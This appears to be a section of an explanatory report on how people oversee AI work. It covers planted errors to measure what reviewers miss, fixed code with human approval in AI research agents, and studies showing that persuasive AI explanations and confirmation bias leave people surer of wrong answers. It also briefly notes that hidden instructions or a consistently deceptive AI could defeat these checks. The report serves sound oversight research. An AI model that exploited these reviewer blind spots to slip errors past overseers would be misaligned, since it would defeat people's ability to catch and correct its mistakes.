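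### Planted errors

An organisation can find out what its overseers miss by planting errors in their normal work. If a doctor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. When overseers have found no errors in the AI's work, the organisation can use this estimate to correct its upper limit on the AI's error rate.

Planted errors also give overseers quick feedback, which ordinary work often doesn't, and they make errors more common. If one output in 100 is wrong and the hospital adds four planted errors per 100, the doctor sees an error in about one output in 20. The hospital then has to make sure no planted error reaches a patient.

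Someone with the missing skill must write the planted errors, since a pharmacologist can't invent a subtle statistical mistake without knowing what one looks like. But a statistician can write 50 flawed analyses once and use them to test many overseers.

An overseer can notice an error and still let it through, so it helps to measure noticing and acting separately. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with 12 experts who had teaching experience. The experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, first alone and then with an AI's scores and reasons in front of them. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, producing 26 usable planted errors. The experts rated their agreement with each AI score, which measured noticing, and could then revise their own score, which measured acting.

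The experts agreed less with the planted error in 77% of random pairings of a planted error with a sound AI score, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The share of errors they would catch is a different figure, which depends on how much disagreement counts as an objection. If the agreement ratings for planted errors and sound scores follow bell curves of equal width, a standard that catches 70% of the errors would also reject 30% of the sound scores, and one that rejects only 5% of the sound scores would catch 27% of the errors.

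Dong and colleagues counted an action as harmful if an expert's revised score moved towards the planted error and away from the right answer. The experts had already recorded their own scores, so an expert who distrusted the AI could leave a score unchanged. Experts could therefore do the job well while rating many planted errors as wrong and rarely revising a score. But a doctor reviewing an AI-written message has to correct an error to stop it from reaching the patient.

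Software could help by asking overseers whether they agree with an output before asking what to do with it. It could then hold back any output an overseer doubted until someone resolved the doubt.

Seeing the AI's comments reduced the experts' average error on the unaltered scores from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Part of this gain may not be real, because the researcher who set the correct scores had also read the AI's comments. The planted errors were also easier than many real ones, because Dong and colleagues kept only those an expert could verify from the video. The study therefore doesn't show how well people notice errors that require a skill they lack.

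### Fixed calculations and human approval

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a procedure that limits what the AI does and when it can continue. AI agents used four datasets to carry out social science studies, from choosing the question to writing the paper. In 100 runs, the AI did everything, including writing the code that prepared and analysed the data. In another 100, the same AI model proposed ideas and interpreted results, but fixed code did the calculations, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper.

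Three independent experts evaluated the results:

| | AI did everything | Fixed code and human approval |
|---|---|---|
| The data could answer the question | 37% | 83% |
| The method for showing cause and effect was credible | 31% | 65% |
| The reported results matched the analysis | 29% | 78% |
| At least one critical failure | 72% | 16% |

The improvement was largest for population registers from China's Qing dynasty, where critical failures fell from 88% to 16%. The AI's training data probably included little about this dataset.

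Another 80 runs suggested that the fixed code and the human approval each helped. The fixed code is more useful for an overseer who lacks a skill, because it works no matter who is overseeing. If a drug company's software always calculated the confidence interval for the difference between the groups and displayed it beside the AI's conclusion, the pharmacologist would not have to remember to calculate it, but would still need to know what it meant.

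Human approval depends much more on who gives it. Someone who approves a method for showing cause and effect has to recognise a bad one. Zhu and colleagues did not study how the approvers behaved or compare approvers with different skills. Even with approval, 35% of the runs failed the test for a credible method, although only 16% counted as critical failures. The approvers could stop a flawed study, so some weak runs may have ended in a refusal. The procedure was therefore probably better at stopping bad research than at producing good research.

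Zhu and colleagues also made a mathematical model of how an overseer should divide their attention between approving one stage of the work and supervising the whole. In simplified notation, the best share for the approval step is

share = ln(*c* × *n* × *g* / *o*) / *g*

Here *g* is how much the overseer's attention achieves at the approval step, *o* is how much it achieves in general supervision, *n* is the number of candidate outputs the AI produces at that stage, and *c* is larger when those candidates are similar in quality. With *c* = 2, *n* = 5, *o* = 2 and *g* = 4, the overseer should spend about 75% of their attention on the approval step. If *g* is only 0.2, because the overseer lacks the skill the step requires, they should spend none of it there. The formula, which the experiment didn't test, illustrates why a required signature adds little if the person signing can't judge the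 work.

### What should an AI assistant show?

An AI could supply the missing skill directly. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two ways to use an AI. In *rater assistance*, a person makes the judgment with an AI's help. In *hybridization*, the person and the AI judge separately, and a rule determines whose answer to use or how to combine the two answers.

They tested both on 1,918 sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini. A fact-checking AI searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate, up to 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave its most common answer. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

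Hybridization used the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was above 62% and the human majority's answer otherwise. The human majority therefore decided 280 sentences. It was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI, so accuracy on the full set rose to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work to help them with the difficult sentences. Only the version that showed search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved average accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not significantly lower it when the verdict was wrong.

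People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, reaching 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who get an answer with a persuasive explanation may simply defer to it. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw the AI's probabilities without evidence they could check, which may partly explain why those probabilities didn't help on average.

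Combining a majority vote of people who saw the evidence with the AI's confident answers gave the best result, 91.3%. But by a later round, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% as people gained practice. Showing them the evidence then made no significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output made them less accurate.

Hybridization could also divide work by skill. The pharmacologist could decide whether a mechanism is plausible, while an AI decides whether a sample is large enough. This works only if someone has measured where each is more accurate. Jain and colleagues could choose a good cut-off because they had the right answers for all 1,918 sentences.

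### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In the Google DeepMind experiment, people had to check whether a sentence was true, which most people can attempt with a search engine. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) asked harder questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers selected questions so that the AI answered about 75% of them correctly. They ran two studies to find out whether people could do better with its help.

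In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. When asked directly, the AI, an early version of ChatGPT, had answered three of them correctly and one incorrectly. Participants first gave their own answer and a probability that it was right. Half then read two arguments by the AI, one for each possible answer. Everyone could question the AI before giving a final answer.

Talking to the AI raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting its original answer. Those who had read both arguments reached 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the analysis found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. The arguments did help when the AI's original answer was wrong. They also made people less easily swayed. On average, participants who had read both arguments multiplied the odds they gave the AI's answer by about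 2.9, compared with about 5 for the others. Someone who started at 50% would move to 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

However, the group that read the arguments had worse Brier scores, probably because an AI that is right three times out of four is usually worth trusting. Recchia and colleagues also found the benefit for wrong answers in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, so it needs a further test.

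Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI had originally been wrong. In 20 of these, the AI had supported the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. In 40, about a fifth of the 192, participants overcame the AI's error through questioning, by catching it contradicting itself, piecing together the right answer from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work against an AI that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

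Study 2 gave people much more time and let them search the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then did about 20 minutes of research. Half the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
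| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, web research and suggested questions | 73% |
| Web research only (ten people) | 73% |
| Always accepting GPT-4's answer | 75% |

The suggestions did not help, perhaps because experts considered only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Accuracy varied widely among the people who worked without AI. Two were right about 90% and 88% of the time, better than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two others were right 50% and 58% of the time.

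Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of the study, which paid $15 for nearly every right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. An AI's long answer makes many claims, most of them true even when the conclusion is false. People may have become more confident in the conclusion each time they confirmed one of these claims.

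### Judges who know the domain

Recchia and colleagues' participants gave correct first answers only 55% of the time, which suggests they knew little about the subjects. A pharmacologist would do much better on questions about drugs, but could be misled in the same way on questions about statistics.

The pharmacologist can check many of the claims in the AI's analysis of the migraine trial. The dose is right, the side effects fit the drug's class and the mechanism is plausible. Each confirmed claim can make the whole analysis look more reliable, including the conclusion that the tablet works. But if the AI gets the pharmacology right in 95% of its analyses, whether or not the statistics are sound, then correct pharmacology is no evidence about the statistics (the likelihood ratio is 1). Domain knowledge can therefore increase misplaced confidence by giving an expert more claims to confirm.

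Domain knowledge also clearly helps. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the AI were less likely to be right. They suggest that many people did well by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the AI's when they didn't.

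A pharmacologist could follow the same strategy by relying on their own judgment for pharmacology and on the AI for statistics. Suppose half of the questions are about pharmacology and half are about statistics. The pharmacologist is right 95% of the time on pharmacology and 55% on statistics, while the AI is right 80% of the time on both.

| Who answers | Pharmacology | Statistics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
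| Pharmacologist alone | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| AI alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Each on their stronger subject | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

This is a good division of labour, but nobody oversees the AI's statistics. The pharmacologist accepts every statistical answer, and one in five is wrong. The strategy also requires the pharmacologist to know the limits of their own knowledge, and many of the clinicians in the French survey did not know theirs. It stops helping once the AI is better than the pharmacologist at both subjects. If the AI were right 97% of the time on everything, using the pharmacologist's answers for half of the questions would lower overall accuracy to 96%.

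Arguments for both answers might help a domain expert more than they helped Recchia's participants. An argument that the migraine tablet has not been shown to work would include the small sample, which the pharmacologist might not have considered. But Recchia and colleagues tested people without domain knowledge, and a pharmacologist who reads about the small sample might still be unable to judge how serious a problem it is.

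### Does the assistant have the skill?

An AI assistant can make up for a missing skill only if it has that skill. Scientists often praised the statistical rigour of AI reviewers, which suggests that assistants could help with statistics. In security, the same hidden instructions could also fool the assistant.

AI systems seem less reliable at judgments that nobody can quickly check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Judging such a proposal often requires skill in forecasting the risks from future AI systems, as well as technical knowledge.

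An AI wrote the proposals and experienced safety researchers scored them. Four researchers first scored each set alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others came from misreadings. Discussing the proposals and keeping only the judgments that researchers felt strongly about raised the estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

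The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the preference 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Almost all the other models were within the range of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

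The models may have had more relevant ability than these scores suggest. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one answered it. The researchers whose preferences were recorded had also discussed their views with a colleague, while the models answered without any discussion.

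AI does much better at research decisions with measurable results. *TasteVal* (2026) had AI models and 24 experts design experiments for eight AI research tasks, and the same coding agent carried them out. The experts had done research directly related to their task and spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject beforehand. Claude Opus 5.5 still used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task.

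Baig and colleagues scored models by their agreement with experts, while *TasteVal* scored them by what their experiments achieved. Similarly, human experts learn best when they find out quickly whether they were right. An AI assistant is therefore likely to be most useful in statistics, where someone can check a calculation, and less dependable for long-term forecasts. Overseers need the most help with those forecasts, because neither they nor the AI has had much chance to learn.

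### Who checks the assistant?

An expert who can't check statistics can't check an AI's statistics either. If an assistant reports that the migraine trial was too small, the pharmacologist has no independent way to judge whether that's true. A pharmacologist who always accepts the assistant's view is as accurate as the assistant, while one who accepts it only when the explanation sounds good is partly judging how well the AI writes. Adding a second AI to check the first doesn't solve this, because the pharmacologist can't independently judge the second AI's answers either, and the two may make the same mistakes.

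Test questions with known answers can partly make up for a missing skill. The pharmacologist can give the assistant trial analyses that a statistician has already marked as sound or flawed, and compare its answers with the statistician's. The pharmacologist can then judge how reliable the assistant is overall without being able to judge the individual analyses.

Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, proposes a procedure of this kind for chemistry. A teacher prepares a laboratory report that is known to be correct, then makes copies that each contain one error. A student gives each version to an AI in a new conversation and goes through three steps:

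1. Ask the AI to calculate and evaluate the result, without hinting that anything is wrong.
2. Tell it that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, without giving details.
3. Ask it to check the report line by line for anything impossible or inconsistent.

The test needs the correct report because an AI that criticises everything would find every error. In a small trial with the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026, the AI found three of five errors at the first step and the other two at the second. It also raised speculative doubts about the correct report but kept the right answer. Five errors are too few to estimate a catch rate, since finding three is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. The steps always came in the same order, so the trial can't show whether the hint helped or the AI only needed a second attempt.

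In one case, the AI detected that a report had used the wrong scale but made a mistake when redoing the calculation. An overseer who relies on an AI to fix errors therefore needs to test its corrections separately.

Suppose a statistician prepares 30 flawed analyses and 30 sound ones, and an assistant flags 27 of the flawed analyses and three of the sound ones. Its catch rate is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 97%, and its false alarm rate is about 10%. If one in ten of the company's real analyses is flawed, half of the assistant's flags will be correct, and only about 1% of the analyses it doesn't flag will be flawed. The pharmacologist could then send flagged analyses to the statistician and accept most of the others. Someone who understands statistics has to work this out, but only once for each assistant, repeating the test whenever the assistant changes.

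The test covers only the kinds of error its author thought of. It is also a poor measure of how well attacks would be caught, because an attacker can look for an error that isn't in the test. In forecasting, the answers become available with time, but an AI's training data may already include the outcomes of past events. For the harm from a rare disaster, there may never be enough answers to build a test.

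When nobody knows the right answers, a test of an AI assistant has to use expert opinion, as Baig and colleagues did. This works badly if the experts lack the skill the assistant is supposed to supply. For example, an AI that correctly answered the Harvard question about a rare disease would have failed a test based on the doctors' and students' most common answer.
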